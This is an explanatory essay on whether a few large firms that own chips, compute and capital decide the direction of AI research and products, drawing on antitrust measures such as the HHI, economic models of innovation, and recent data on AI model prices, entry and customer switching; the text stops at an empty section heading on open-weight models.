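# Market concentration and control over the direction of AI

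## What concentration means, and the steps of the claim

A few very large companies own much of what is needed to train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models: advanced chips, data centres and money. According to a widely held argument, these companies therefore also decide the direction of AI, meaning which problems researchers take up, which systems developers build and what people use them for. The argument is about who chooses, for example, whether AI improves faster at targeting advertisements or at spotting crop disease, not about how fast AI improves overall.

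Other people accept the fact but reject the conclusion, because they think rival firms, governments or organised citizens constrain the companies. The disagreement is hard to follow without some vocabulary from economics, which distinguishes a "concentrated" market from a "powerful" firm.

### The AI supply chain

Every AI product depends on a sequence of inputs, each with its own market. Economists call a firm "upstream" if it supplies another firm, and "downstream" if it buys that input and sells nearer to the final user. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) follows the chain up to minerals such as gallium, a metal that chipmakers use and that refiners recover as a by-product of aluminium ore. The Chinese state-owned company Chalco produces it. Chipmakers also need machines that print circuits onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.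 TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture processors, then packages each processor with fast memory from suppliers such as SK Hynix of South Korea. Nvidia designs the best-known AI processors and has other companies manufacture them.

Data centres come next. Amazon is one of the "hyperscalers", the very large owners of data centres. It fills buildings with processors, buys electricity from utilities such as Dominion Energy in Virginia, and rents out the computing capacity, or "compute", as a cloud service. OpenAI uses compute to train foundation models, large general-purpose models that can support many products. It also needs data, some of which it licenses from companies such as the discussion site Reddit. Applications are at the downstream end. Microsoft, for example, puts AI models in its word processor and spreadsheet.

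Size helps at every layer, though for different reasons. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points to high fixed costs and long development times in chips, to heavy capital spending and the difficulty of switching supplier in cloud services, and to network effects in applications, where a product becomes more useful as more people join. It also warns about vertical integration, where one firm owns several successive layers. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres, trains the Gemini models and offers them to users through its search engine. Such a company can use what it owns at one layer to favour its own products at another.

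### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

In a market where four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squared shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which sum to an HHI of 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the largest firm, with four times the share of the smallest, contributes sixteen times as much to the index. The index ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. This market is therefore a little more concentrated than one with four equal firms, which would score 2,500.

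The two US agencies that review mergers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. Five equal firms give an HHI of 2,000 and six give 1,667, so a market of equal firms is highly concentrated if it has five or fewer. Under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, although the companies can rebut the presumption with evidence. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the HHI would rise by 400, to 3,400.

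The threshold is a judgement about risk, and the agencies have changed it over time. They set it at 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) recounts that both agencies kept the 2023 guidelines in February 2025, though many lawyers had expected the second Trump administration to drop them. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's new chairman, explained that he preferred stability to wholesale change.

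The calculation depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the market. Drawing it too widely makes the leading firms look small, while drawing it too narrowly makes almost any firm look like a monopolist. Akimitsu draws it where buyers have no ready substitute and finds that concentration rises upstream, from an HHI of about 1,150 for the use of leading AI models to the maximum of 10,000 for ASML's machines.

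### Why concentration does not prove power

Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above the cost of producing one more unit, or to worsen its terms, without losing its customers. Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, argues that concentration is a poor measure of market power because it results from how firms compete: "Competition drives concentration, however, not vice versa." A high HHI can occur with weak or fierce competition, depending on the market, and Syverson works through a model of each case.

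In the Cournot model, firms sell an identical product and each chooses how much to produce, given what the others produce. Extra output pushes down the market price. A large firm loses more from that fall than a small one because it sells more, so it limits its output. A firm's margin, as a share of its price, equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent). If the elasticity is 2 in the four-firm market above, the largest firm earns a margin of 20 percent and the smallest 5 percent, and the average, weighted by sales, is 15 percent. That average equals the HHI, with shares written as fractions (0.30), divided by 2, so in this model more concentration does mean more market power.

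The other model, which Syverson simplifies from work by the economists Marc Melitz and Gianmarco Ottaviano, has many firms with different costs selling products that are only partly interchangeable. If customers become more willing to switch, high-cost firms can no longer cover their costs, so they leave the market and their sales go to low-cost firms. Concentration rises while the average margin falls. In the model, reducing the obstacles to switching by seven-eighths halves the average margin but doubles the average profit of the remaining firms, because each sells far more. Someone who looked only at market shares and profits would conclude that a monopoly problem was growing, even though customers were getting a better deal.

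The economist Harold Demsetz argued similarly in 1973 that concentration can rise because efficient firms expand. Carlton (2020), in *Some Observations on Claims That Rising Market Power Is Responsible for U.S. Economy Ills*, finds some support for this in the US economy, where concentration and productivity have tended to grow together. But Carlton adds that the gains seem to have gone into higher margins rather than lower prices. So efficiency may explain how a firm became large but not how it uses its position afterwards.

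That depends partly on contestability, which is how easily another firm could enter and take business away. A contestable market is "open to entry by potential rivals" (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong). Even a sole seller in such a market has reason to keep its price down, because a high price would attract a competitor. The OECD economists treat contestability over time as the critical issue for AI, ahead of how concentrated the markets are today. Nobody yet knows how contestable they will be. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) builds four scenarios from two unknowns, how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Every scenario carries a risk of excessive concentration, though at different layers of the chain, and suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four.

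A supplier can also have power without charging a high price. Suppose a start-up trains its models in one company's data centres, using software written for that company's chips. The start-up's managers can work out for themselves that they should avoid projects the data-centre owner would dislike. This influence, which comes from dependence and needs no order or threat, is called structural power. Prices are a bad guide to it. Akimitsu explains that a rise in an input's price affects the final product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 2 percent of the cost, a 10 percent rise in its price adds about 0.2 percent. Gallium makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, but a manufacturer that needs gallium and cannot get it cannot make its chips. The Chinese government put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned their sale to the United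 States in 2024. It could do so because buyers already depended on Chinese gallium. Economists call it foreclosure when a company uses control of an essential input or sales channel to shut out its rivals.

### The four steps of the claim

The claim that a few firms decide the direction of AI combines four statements, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **A few firms hold the inputs.** Market shares can establish this, provided that the analyst draws the market sensibly. Evidence on entry matters too: how much money and time a newcomer would need.
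2. **The owners control those who depend on them.** Shares cannot establish this. The relevant evidence is in contracts, in the cost of moving to another supplier, and in cases where an owner cut off a customer or changed the terms. Cases where a customer defied a supplier and suffered nothing count against it.
3. **That control changes what researchers study.** This takes a comparison between researchers who rely on company money or compute and similar researchers who do not, or between the same people before and after they began to rely on it. Otherwise the cause could run the other way, with companies simply funding people who already share their interests.
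4. **That control changes which systems people get to use, and on what terms.** The evidence has to point to a product, price or safeguard that would have been different with more independent firms in the market.

The fourth statement does not depend on the third, because a company could leave its scientists entirely free and still decide which of their inventions to sell. Both depend on the second, which is the statement people most often take for granted once they have seen the market shares.

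### Three explanations for the same facts

Even if all four statements hold, concentration may not be the cause. A passage in *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, shows how easily different causes can be confused. Within a few sentences, it moves from a handful of firms that control data and chips, to economies of scale, to a company that learns more about its users and so makes more money from them. Concentration, returns to scale and the profit motive are separate explanations, and they imply different outcomes if a court broke up a monopoly.

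Imagine that one firm sells every leading AI model and a court splits it into four equal companies. The HHI falls from 10,000 to 2,500. If concentration shaped the direction of AI, that direction should now change. Four sets of managers, rather than one, choose projects. A scientist whose idea one company rejects can take it to another, and any of the four can win customers with a feature that the monopolist had no reason to offer.

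If the profit motive was responsible, much less would change, because all four companies would pursue the same paying customers. A tutoring system in a language with few speakers, most of them poor, would attract no more investment than before. Competition might make some things worse, since a monopolist with money to spare can afford long-term research or extra safety testing that a company struggling to stay in business may skip. Someone who accepts this explanation should expect little from a break-up and look to public funding or regulation instead.

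Returns to scale lead to a third prediction. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, argue that the high fixed cost of training pushes the market for foundation models towards concentration and possibly towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and 100 million people want one. A single company must recover $10 from each customer. Four companies that each train their own model and share the customers equally must each recover $40 per customer. They can charge more or train weaker models, and whichever pulls ahead will have the lowest cost per customer and can undercut the rest. After some years, one company may again serve the whole market. Researchers would keep favouring methods that need enormous amounts of compute as long as those methods worked best, regardless of who owned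 the machines.

These causes can operate together. A firm pursuing profit may gain a monopoly through returns to scale, then use its power to shut out rivals. The number of firms training leading models cannot show which causes are at work, because a low number is consistent with each of the three.

### Countervailing power and the four positions

In *American Capitalism* (1952), John Kenneth Galbraith looked to large firms' customers, suppliers and workers to restrain them, whereas most economists had looked only to their competitors. In a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), he called the organised strength of these groups "countervailing power" and argued that concentration tends to create it, because a powerful firm has profits worth bargaining for. For example, steelworkers formed a strong union against strong steel companies. Large grocery chains forced down the prices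 charged by large food producers, often just by leaving a supplier unsure of the next order.

Galbraith also saw that when buyers want more than sellers can supply, a seller has no reason to give way to any one buyer. This limit applies to any shortage, including one of AI chips. Other economists doubted that the public gains much even when a large buyer wins a discount. *Countervailing Power* (Snyder, 2008) reviews models in which stronger buyers leave consumers paying more. The term "countervailing power" now covers any organised power that limits large firms, including that of a state.

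People hold four main positions on who, if anyone, restrains the largest AI companies. Some accept the whole claim that a few rich firms decide the direction of AI. Others reply that competition, including from "open-weight" models that anyone may download and run, leaves each firm little room to decide anything alone. A third group holds that governments have the final say, because they make the laws, control exports and can overrule any company. A fourth group holds that citizens, workers and creators can change the direction themselves if they organise and use strikes, lawsuits, boycotts and votes.

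## The case that a few rich firms decide the direction of AI

The writers who accept the whole claim disagree about where the companies' power comes from. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, and the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded, point to infrastructure, because most people who work on advanced AI need compute that a few companies own. The economist Cecilia Rikap points to knowledge, which the companies gather from universities and start-ups and keep for themselves. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, care most about the result, which they think is too many machines that replace workers and too few that help them.

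### Three accounts of corporate power

*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came from existing methods, which worked much better once companies supplied them with enormous amounts of data and compute, rather than from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. The turning point was AlexNet, an image-recognition system that researchers in Toronto built in 2012 with graphics chips meant for video games. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) notes that AlexNet's makers expected further gains simply from faster chips and bigger datasets. Unlike a university, a company with data centres and hundreds of millions of users could act on that prediction immediately.

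Whittaker uses "capture" to mean that the people who ought to examine an industry come to depend on it. She compares this to the Cold War, when the US military funded much academic science, influenced what scholars studied and helped to punish dissenters. She fears that the public will now know less about the harms of AI, since many of the people who could uncover them rely on the companies for money or computing power. The AI Now Institute's 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, goes further and describes the field as "not just co-opted but constituted" by the logic of a few dominant firms. On this view, researchers came to believe that bigger models are better partly because that belief suited the companies with the most compute.

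Rikap calls a firm an "intellectual monopoly" if it continually turns knowledge that many people produced into assets that it alone controls. In *The Digital Innovation Race* (2021), she and Bengt-Åke Lundvall describe large technology companies that write scientific papers with many universities but seldom share patent ownership. The universities get publications, while the companies get methods they can combine with data and code that their academic partners cannot see, and become better at spotting and absorbing the next useful idea. The universities remain formally independent but work on parts of a plan the companies drew up. *US Big Tech and the US Government*, from the British think tank Common Wealth, concludes, much as Rikap does, that open-source software is not enough and that governments should decide democratically which technologies to develop, build a joint alternative to the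 companies' clouds, and use public purchasing to steer development.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that higher productivity does not automatically make workers better off. An employer who automates a task gets more output per worker but may need fewer workers. Wages rise if technology also creates new tasks for people and if workers can bargain for a share of the gain. Some automation does little even for productivity. A self-service checkout, for example, saves the shop a cashier's wage but leaves the customer to do the scanning. Acemoglu and Johnson blame a vision of progress that treats matching or replacing humans as the goal, and they think technology leaders have enough wealth and prestige to persuade politicians, journalists and engineers to share it. Their *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) returns to the British cotton weavers, whose real wages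 did not rise for decades while cotton grew into one of the country's largest industries. In 2023, they and their colleague David Autor proposed that the US government tax labour and machinery more equally and pay for research on tools that make workers more capable.

A thought experiment shows how the three accounts differ. Suppose a government gave every university free use of a large supercomputer. That would address much of Whittaker's complaint but little of Rikap's, because companies could still absorb whatever the universities discovered. Acemoglu and Johnson's judgment would depend on whether the researchers used the machine to automate more jobs.

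### How the companies influence research

Access to compute gives companies structural power over academic research through a series of ordinary decisions. Suppose a university laboratory invents a new way to train language models. Reviewers ask for a test at large scale, which Varoquaux and colleagues describe as a common request. The laboratory cannot pay for one (in 2024 a single Nvidia H100 chip cost up to $40,000), so its head looks for a company that will donate cloud credits and proposes a topic the company is likely to find useful. A year later, the students know that company's platform and the laboratory's code runs on it, so the next project starts there too.

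Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, acknowledges that such credits give researchers tools they could not otherwise afford, but warns that depending on them may steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider. Providers can also use their terms of service to define which research they permit, a power Marciniak calls private governance. Marciniak draws these mechanisms from a review of other people's work and does not estimate how often they change a project.

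Start-ups face a similar dependence on a larger scale. Three large cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, according to figures that Varoquaux and colleagues collect, and start-ups paid as much as 80 to 90 percent of their early funding to cloud providers. In the AI Now Institute's account of the best-known case, as it stood in 2025, OpenAI received cheap compute from Microsoft and in return committed to spend billions of dollars on cloud services and share 20 percent of its revenue. But by the same account, OpenAI had escaped its exclusive arrangement, and its board could invoke a clause that would cut Microsoft off from its most advanced technology. AI Now describes the relationship as mutual dependence, which is a weaker claim than control.

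The cost of compute may also affect how people use AI. In 2024 OpenAI softened its ban on military uses of its products, and it later formed a partnership with the defence company Anduril. Varoquaux and colleagues connect the change to OpenAI's need for revenue and its ties to Microsoft, which already worked with the US military. The order of events fits their explanation, but armed forces are also attractive customers for companies with no ties to a cloud provider.

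Critics of the infrastructure argument often mention DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in January 2025 released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest after using far less compute. The AI Now Institute replies that such models still need a great deal of compute to answer questions, and that cheaper AI leads people to use more of it, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent on the news while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose, as one would expect if investors thought cheap models would help companies that sell products to the public. This is a good argument about who makes money from AI, but a weaker one about who directs it, since no American cloud company chose DeepSeek's methods.

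DeepL, a German translation company, trained its own models in a Swedish data centre and relied on carefully chosen data because it could not match the quantity Google had. *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) argues that European start-ups deepen the continent's dependence on a few US firms, and treats DeepL as the obvious counterexample. But *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like* (2026), their introduction to the same AI Now series, reports that by spring 2026 DeepL had entered a partnership with Amazon's cloud business. DeepL had worked independently for years on one well-defined task, and the partnership alone doesn't show whether Amazon will have any say in what it studies next.

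Hiring affects research more directly, because it changes who researchers work for. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website. Companies also spend billions of dollars to hire a start-up's best staff without buying the start-up. The academics most likely to leave are highly cited and about five years into their careers. When one leaves, the university loses decades of work on topics the researcher would have chosen freely, and doctoral students lose a supervisor.

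An employer can also object to what its researchers publish. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper that criticised large language models. Gebru says she was fired, while Google said she resigned. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* (2021) reports that she then founded an independent institute with $3.7 million from charitable foundations. That is about 1.5 percent of the pay package that Meta reportedly offered one person.

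Company money also reaches people who stay in universities. Biometric Update lists several of Whittaker's examples, including sponsored doctorates, company offices on campus and a joint programme on fairness in AI between Amazon and the National Science Foundation, a US government funding agency. Amazon helped to pay for the programme but took no part in selecting the winners, so any influence would have come from the choice of subject. A programme on fairness suits a scholar who wants to make an automated hiring system fairer, but one who thinks employers should not use such a system at all may not apply.

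Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, lead even researchers who take no company money to adopt the companies' preferences. A record score helps a researcher win prizes, grants and a permanent job, and for more than a decade record scores have tended to come from larger models. Someone who studies how to make a small model express uncertainty has no comparable score to report.

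Free software from large firms also influences the direction of research. Many researchers write their models in PyTorch, which began at Meta, or TensorFlow, which Google created. Companies can then easily adopt their code and hire their students already trained in the software. A method that suits neither the software nor the usual chips will run slowly and look worse in comparisons, whatever its merits. *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024) finds that open models and tools let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend AI, but that openness alone leaves the concentration of power in place.

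Over time, this can change what a field regards as progress. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, found that influential machine-learning papers promoted performance more often than any other value. Varoquaux and colleagues give examples of useful work that this standard overlooks. In one study, simple statistical methods matched deep learning at predicting who would stay free of seizures after epilepsy treatment. A robot that could serve dishes and do other household tasks used a 22-megabyte vision model with 11 million parameters. Varoquaux and colleagues also argued that the gains from scale were levelling off, but that argument is out of date now that much larger and more capable models exist. Their examples still matter because they concern problems that a small model already solves and that attract little prestige.

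### The economics of directed innovation

None of these channels explains what the companies want, but the economic model in *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) supplies a motive. In the model, each of a fixed number of scientists works on whichever of two technologies pays more. The payoff depends on how many people will buy the invention, the markup (the gap between price and cost as a share of cost), and how much of the benefit the inventor can charge for. It excludes harm to outsiders and any benefit that nobody pays for.

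Evidence from other industries supports the model. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found that a 1 percent larger market for a type of drug led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs of that type. Seed companies breed crops to resist pests found in the United States and other rich countries, so those seeds do worse in poor countries with different pests.

Suppose an AI company has one research team free and two possible projects, each costing $20 million. One would help advertisers find likely buyers, and the other would let farmers identify a crop disease from a photograph.

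| | Advertising | Crop disease |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 advertisers | 10 million farmers |
| Company's margin per customer | $10,000 | $3 |
| Company's return | $100 million | $30 million |
| Company's gain after the $20 million cost | $80 million | $10 million |
| Benefit to society | $70 million | $300 million |
| Society's gain after the $20 million cost | $50 million | $280 million |

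Each farmer saves $30 worth of crops but pays little, because most are poor and one farmer can pass a diagnosis on to the neighbours. The company therefore earns only $30 million of the $300 million benefit. Advertisers gain $250 million in extra sales, but $180 million of that comes from competitors, so society gains only $70 million. The company earns $100 million from the advertisers, which is more than the whole benefit to society. It chooses advertising and earns $70 million more than it would have from the farmers, while society gains $230 million less.

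Acemoglu derives a formula for the size of such distortions. Let $n$ be the amount of technology 2 relative to technology 1, $\mu$ the markup on each and $\tau$ the harm each does to outsiders:

$$\frac{n_{\text{best}}}{n_{\text{market}}} = \left[\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_2} \times \frac{1+\mu_2}{1+\mu_1} \times \frac{1-\tau_2}{1-\tau_1}\right]^{k}$$

A result below 1 means the market produces too much of technology 2. The exponent $k$ magnifies the distortion, and $k$ is larger when the economy can easily substitute one technology for the other and when past discoveries in a field make the next ones easier.

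In one application, technology 2 is automation and technology 1 is anything that makes workers more productive. Workers who lose their jobs typically earn about 15 percent less in their next one. So when an employer saves $100 in wages by automating, society saves only about $85, the value of the worker's time elsewhere. Acemoglu combines this gap with estimates of how many jobs robots displace and gets a harm of 0.07. The two markups are assumed to be equal, so they cancel out, and $k$ is about 2.8. The result is $0.93^{2.8}$, or 0.82, so the best ratio of automation to other technology is 18 percent below the market's. The loss to society equals about 1 percent of consumption. Other versions of the calculation give values from 0.34 to 0.91 instead of 0.82. The main estimate uses patents from 1986 to 2015, so it describes industrial automation before modern AI.

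In health care, pricing power alone distorts research, whereas it plays no part in the automation estimate. Acemoglu estimates a markup of 0.46 for companies that prevent disease and 1.70 for those that treat it. Even with harm to outsiders set to zero, the formula implies that the ratio of treatment to prevention should be about 0.43 times what the market produces.

### Arrow's replacement effect

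A company that already dominates a market has a further reason to avoid certain inventions, which Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose a search company earns $100 million a year from advertising. For $30 million, it could develop an assistant that answers questions directly. The assistant would earn $120 million a year but make the search page obsolete. The company would gain only $20 million in the first year, less than the development cost. A newcomer with no search page to lose would gain the full $120 million. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the incumbent's new profit partly replaces profit it already had.

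The effect is strongest when the incumbent feels safe. If a newcomer is about to build the assistant, the $100 million will disappear whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent has as much reason to build it as anyone else, and may have more. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist will often outspend a newcomer for an invention, because a monopoly earns more than two competitors together. The incumbent could also buy the newcomer.

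Google's history fits Arrow's account fairly well. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017, but OpenAI beat Google to a public release with ChatGPT in November 2022. Targeted advertising brought in about 80 percent of Google's revenue that year, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for adverts. Microsoft, which had little to lose because its share of the search market was small, paid for much of OpenAI's compute. Expense and unreliability could also explain Google's delay. The chairman of its parent company said a chatbot query cost ten times as much as an ordinary search, and early chatbots made embarrassing mistakes.

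### Would many small firms choose differently?

The most serious objection is that the profit motive, rather than concentration, explains these choices. Acemoglu's automation estimate supports this objection, because when markups are equal, the distortion comes entirely from harm that employers ignore, and small factories ignore it just as large ones do.

More firms can even mean less variety. A monopolist with two research teams and the two projects in the table would assign one team to each, since a second advertising system would only take customers from the first. If the teams belonged to separate companies, both working on advertising and sharing the $100 million equally, each company would keep $30 million after costs, while crop disease would bring in only $10 million. Both would therefore choose advertising, and the farmers would get nothing. Peter Steiner described the same pattern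 in radio in 1952. Competing stations may all play the most popular type of programme, while a monopolist with several stations has reason to offer something different on each.

The outcome changes if the rivals cut their prices. Suppose a price war halves the total return from advertising to $50 million. Each company then keeps $5 million, and either would earn more by switching to crop disease. Competition redirects research when it reduces an unusually high margin in the favoured market, as it might in Acemoglu's health-care case, but adding companies without reducing that margin is not enough. Competition can also bring about inventions that incumbents suppress because of the replacement effect, so the argument is strongest for products that threaten a dominant firm's existing business.

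AI Now also replies that an owner of data centres profits when the whole field uses more compute, while a company that rents compute would rather use less. Suppose a large model brings in $30 million and needs compute that rents for $10 million, while a small one brings in $25 million and needs compute that rents for $2 million. A company that rents keeps $20 million from the large model and $23 million from the small one, so it builds the small one. If providing the compute costs its owner half the rental price, the owner keeps $25 million from the large model and $24 million from the small one, so it builds the large one. Ownership changes the direction of research here even though both companies want only profit.

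This reply depends on a wide gap between the price and the cost of compute. More competition among cloud companies would narrow that gap, and renters would start to prefer the large model too. Breaking up the cloud companies could therefore produce more of the bigger-is-better research that AI Now opposes.

Acemoglu and Johnson reply with an argument that depends less on prices. Acemoglu notes that whole industries can fall for a fashion, and argues that dominant companies, together with research ideas from the 1950s and 1960s, pushed AI too far towards automation. Discoveries in a field make further discoveries there easier, so a choice that a few companies made years ago could still guide many small companies today. Acemoglu does not estimate the size of this effect. It is plausible, but it implies that breaking up the large companies now would come too late to change much by itself. Acemoglu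 and Johnson accept this in *Power and Progress*, where they treat breaking up technology giants as a complement to taxes and subsidies that redirect research.

Politics is the best remaining link between concentration and the profit motive. A few very large companies can afford to lobby against a law that would make them pay for the harm they cause, and each has enough at stake to do it alone. A thousand small companies would want to stop the law just as much, but each would be tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying.

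## The case that competition limits what those firms can decide

A company can own enormous data centres and still have little choice about how to use them. If its customers can leave, it has to build what they want, at a price they will pay, before a rival does.

### Temporary monopolies and the threat of entry

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the argument its best-known form. In *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy*, first published in 1942, Schumpeter (1950) complained that economists thought too much about price competition between similar firms. He argued that the competition that mattered came from new products, technologies and ways of organising a business, and that it threatened a firm's survival rather than its margins. For example, neighbourhood shops may tacitly agree to keep prices high, and one more small shop may change nothing, but department stores and mail-order houses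 eventually take customers from all of them. Schumpeter called this process "creative destruction".

In this account, monopolies seldom last unless a government protects them. An innovator earns high profits for a time, and those profits attract investors to the next innovator. A single seller can keep its position for decades only if it does not behave like a monopolist, because the threat of replacement "disciplines before it attacks". Schumpeter also defended some practices that look restrictive, such as patents and long contracts, arguing that few people would make a risky investment without some protection. By that reasoning, a data centre may have been worth building only because an AI developer signed a long cloud contract with its owner.

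Schumpeter and Arrow disagree mainly about how safe a dominant firm feels. Arrow described an incumbent that was secure from competition, and Schumpeter thought such security was rare. Google's slowness to release a chatbot fits Arrow's view, but the arrival of ChatGPT from a competitor is the kind of threat Schumpeter expected dominant firms to face.

*Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982), which summarises a book William Baumol wrote with John Panzar and Robert Willig, sets out when the threat of entry alone is enough to hold down an incumbent's prices. In a perfectly contestable market, a newcomer has the same technology as the incumbent, and customers consider its product just as good. It can judge from the incumbent's current prices whether entry will be profitable, and it can leave whenever it likes and recover everything it spent on entering. Any unusual profit then attracts a "hit-and-run"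 competitor, which undercuts the incumbent, collects the profit and leaves before prices change. Even a monopolist can therefore earn only a normal return. With two or more sellers, the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit.

Training an AI model does not meet the condition that a firm can leave the market without losing what it spent to enter. Economists distinguish a fixed cost, which stays the same however much a firm sells, from a sunk cost, which the firm cannot recover if it leaves. An airliner is a fixed cost but largely not a sunk one, because the airline can sell it or fly it on another route. A training run that produces an unsuccessful model is both a fixed cost and a sunk one.

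Suppose an incumbent earns $400 million a year above its running costs, and a newcomer would have to spend $1 billion to train an equally good model. If the newcomer could always recover the full training cost by selling the model, even three months of profit would justify entering. But if nobody would buy it, the newcomer has to consider how the incumbent will react. The incumbent has already spent its own billion, so it would rather cut its price almost to running cost than lose its customers. The newcomer expects this and stays out, so the incumbent keeps earning its $400 million a year. Baumol acknowledged that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and offered the theory of contestable markets as a benchmark.

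Easy entry can also be wasteful. Baumol proved that when demand is growing and capacity is cheaper to build in bulk, a firm that expands in stages may be unable to find prices that keep every newcomer out, even if it can supply the market more cheaply than several firms could. The newcomers then duplicate capacity the incumbent has already built.

### Entry and prices since 2024

The OECD has tried to measure how much competition there is between AI models. Its researchers collect the prices that cloud companies publish for each model and match them with the model's scores on standard tests. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. According to OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on the method, the researchers assume that a typical user sends three tokens for every one the model returns. A model that costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens therefore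 has a combined price of

$$0.75 \times \$2 + 0.25 \times \$10 = \$4$$

They adjust this figure for models that bill customers for hidden reasoning steps. Then, for each month, they find the cheapest model at each level of quality and call this set the AI Economic Frontier. A model off the frontier costs more than another of the same quality.

The OECD found that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026, and the number of models on sale rose from 22 to 453. The number of developers on the frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and they typically stayed there for only a few months. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by nearly 80 percent over the 27 months, or roughly half each year. Using an earlier round of the data, *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) found that cheaper and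 better models replaced an average of 30 percent of those on the frontier each month.

These figures are good evidence that customers have alternatives, but weaker evidence that they use them. A count of developers gives a tiny company the same weight as OpenAI, and the OECD acknowledges that data on market shares are hard to get. André and colleagues counted more than 12,000 AI applications, but a few, such as ChatGPT, attracted most of the users. The prices are list prices, which exclude any private discounts. The data may also under-represent China because of restrictions on access.

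A lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill, because an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If the price per token falls by 80 percent but a task takes 20 times as many tokens, the task costs four times as much.

### Do customers switch?

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, looked at what customers used. Most of their data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. The rest came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft and a third had a post at Amazon, both of which sell cloud services.

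The leading company on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025. Anthropic peaked at half of all usage early in the year, Google passed 40 percent around midyear, and xAI took customers from both after it released a coding model in August. By December, the ten most popular models accounted for about 60 percent of usage, and all ten had been released after February.

The price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, also fell about a thousandfold in two years. That is much steeper than the 80 percent fall in the OECD's index because it tracks the cheapest model at one fixed standard, whereas the index covers language models in general. Customers seem to have spent their savings on better models, since the average price they paid per token stayed fairly steady during 2025.

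Companies seldom cut the price of an existing closed model, which only the developer and its chosen partners can offer. In a typical week, price changes affected 0.9 percent of closed-model use and 10.5 percent of open-weight model use. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as its predecessor, so customers gained through better quality. Schumpeter argued that a price that stays the same while the product improves should not automatically count as rigid.

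Frequent changes in which model leads can make customers seem more willing to switch companies than they are. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of the leading OpenAI and Google models hardly changed, so customers had moved to a newer product from the same company. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of those firms still did more than 90 percent of their work with one model, and because Azure mainly sold OpenAI's models, the second model may well have come from the same developer. Fradkin (2025) inferred in *Demand for LLMs*, a preliminary study of OpenRouter, that models differ enough for their makers to keep some control over prices.

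More recent figures suggest that businesses are becoming less attached to one supplier. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) uses transactions from more than 70,000 business customers of the company, which sells corporate cards and expense software. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among US businesses for the first time, and 52 percent of the businesses that used either company used both. A business that already pays two suppliers can drop one fairly easily.

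Users have less choice within any particular kind of work. On OpenRouter, the HHI for translation approached 8,000, and uses including programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. These scores are far above the US agencies' threshold of 1,800. Demirer and colleagues warn that these categories are not necessarily markets in the legal sense. Even so, an HHI of 4,000 is about as concentrated as a market split equally between two or three sellers, although the site has dozens of developers.

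### How open-weight models lower prices

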